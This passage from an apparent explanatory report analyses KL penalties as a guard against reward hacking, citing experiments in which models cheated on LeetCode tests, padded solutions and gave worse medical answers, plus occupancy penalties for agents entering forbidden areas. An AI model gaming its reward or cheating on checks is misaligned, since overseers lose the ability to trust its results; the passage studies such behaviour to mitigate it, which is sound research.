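|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty almost prevents the cheating from spreading, while a weak one hardly slows it. The penalty also holds back real improvements, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on why it scores well. If the trusted model finds a brilliant solution 1% of the time, and that solution earns 1 point more than an ordinary one, its share rises to only 2.7% when $\beta$ is 1.

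The experiments fit this pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ restored the appropriateness of the medical answers only by preventing the model from learning. Coverage and length also stayed close to those of the untrained model. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, a KL penalty reduced the difference between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 1.42, a smaller reduction than any of their four methods achieved. It also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 89.8% to 88.2%. Limiting the size of each update reduced the difference slightly less, to 1.55, perhaps because many small updates can still move a policy far from where it started.

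Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ throughout training, but their model still padded its solutions. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward. If padding can earn more than 100 extra points, a $\beta$ of 0.1 is far too small to matter.

The penalty also does not remove faults that the trusted policy already has. In the LeetCode audit experiments, the model cheated in a quarter of its answers at the start of training. If the trusted policy cheats that often, then with a $\beta$ of 1 and a gain of 1 point for cheating, the best policy would cheat almost half the time.

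For agents that act over many steps, a penalty on individual actions can miss a large change in behaviour. Suppose that under its trusted policy, a robot has a 0.01% chance at each step of driving into a forbidden area, and a new policy raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.04 per step, but over 300 steps the chance of entering the area rises from 3% to 95%.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes penalising changes in occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Entering the forbidden area would then incur a large penalty, because the trusted robot almost never goes there. The designer has to estimate these frequencies from recorded behaviour, which is harder than comparing the probabilities of single actions. The penalty would also apply to a robot that found a faster, safe route through an unfamiliar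 aisle.
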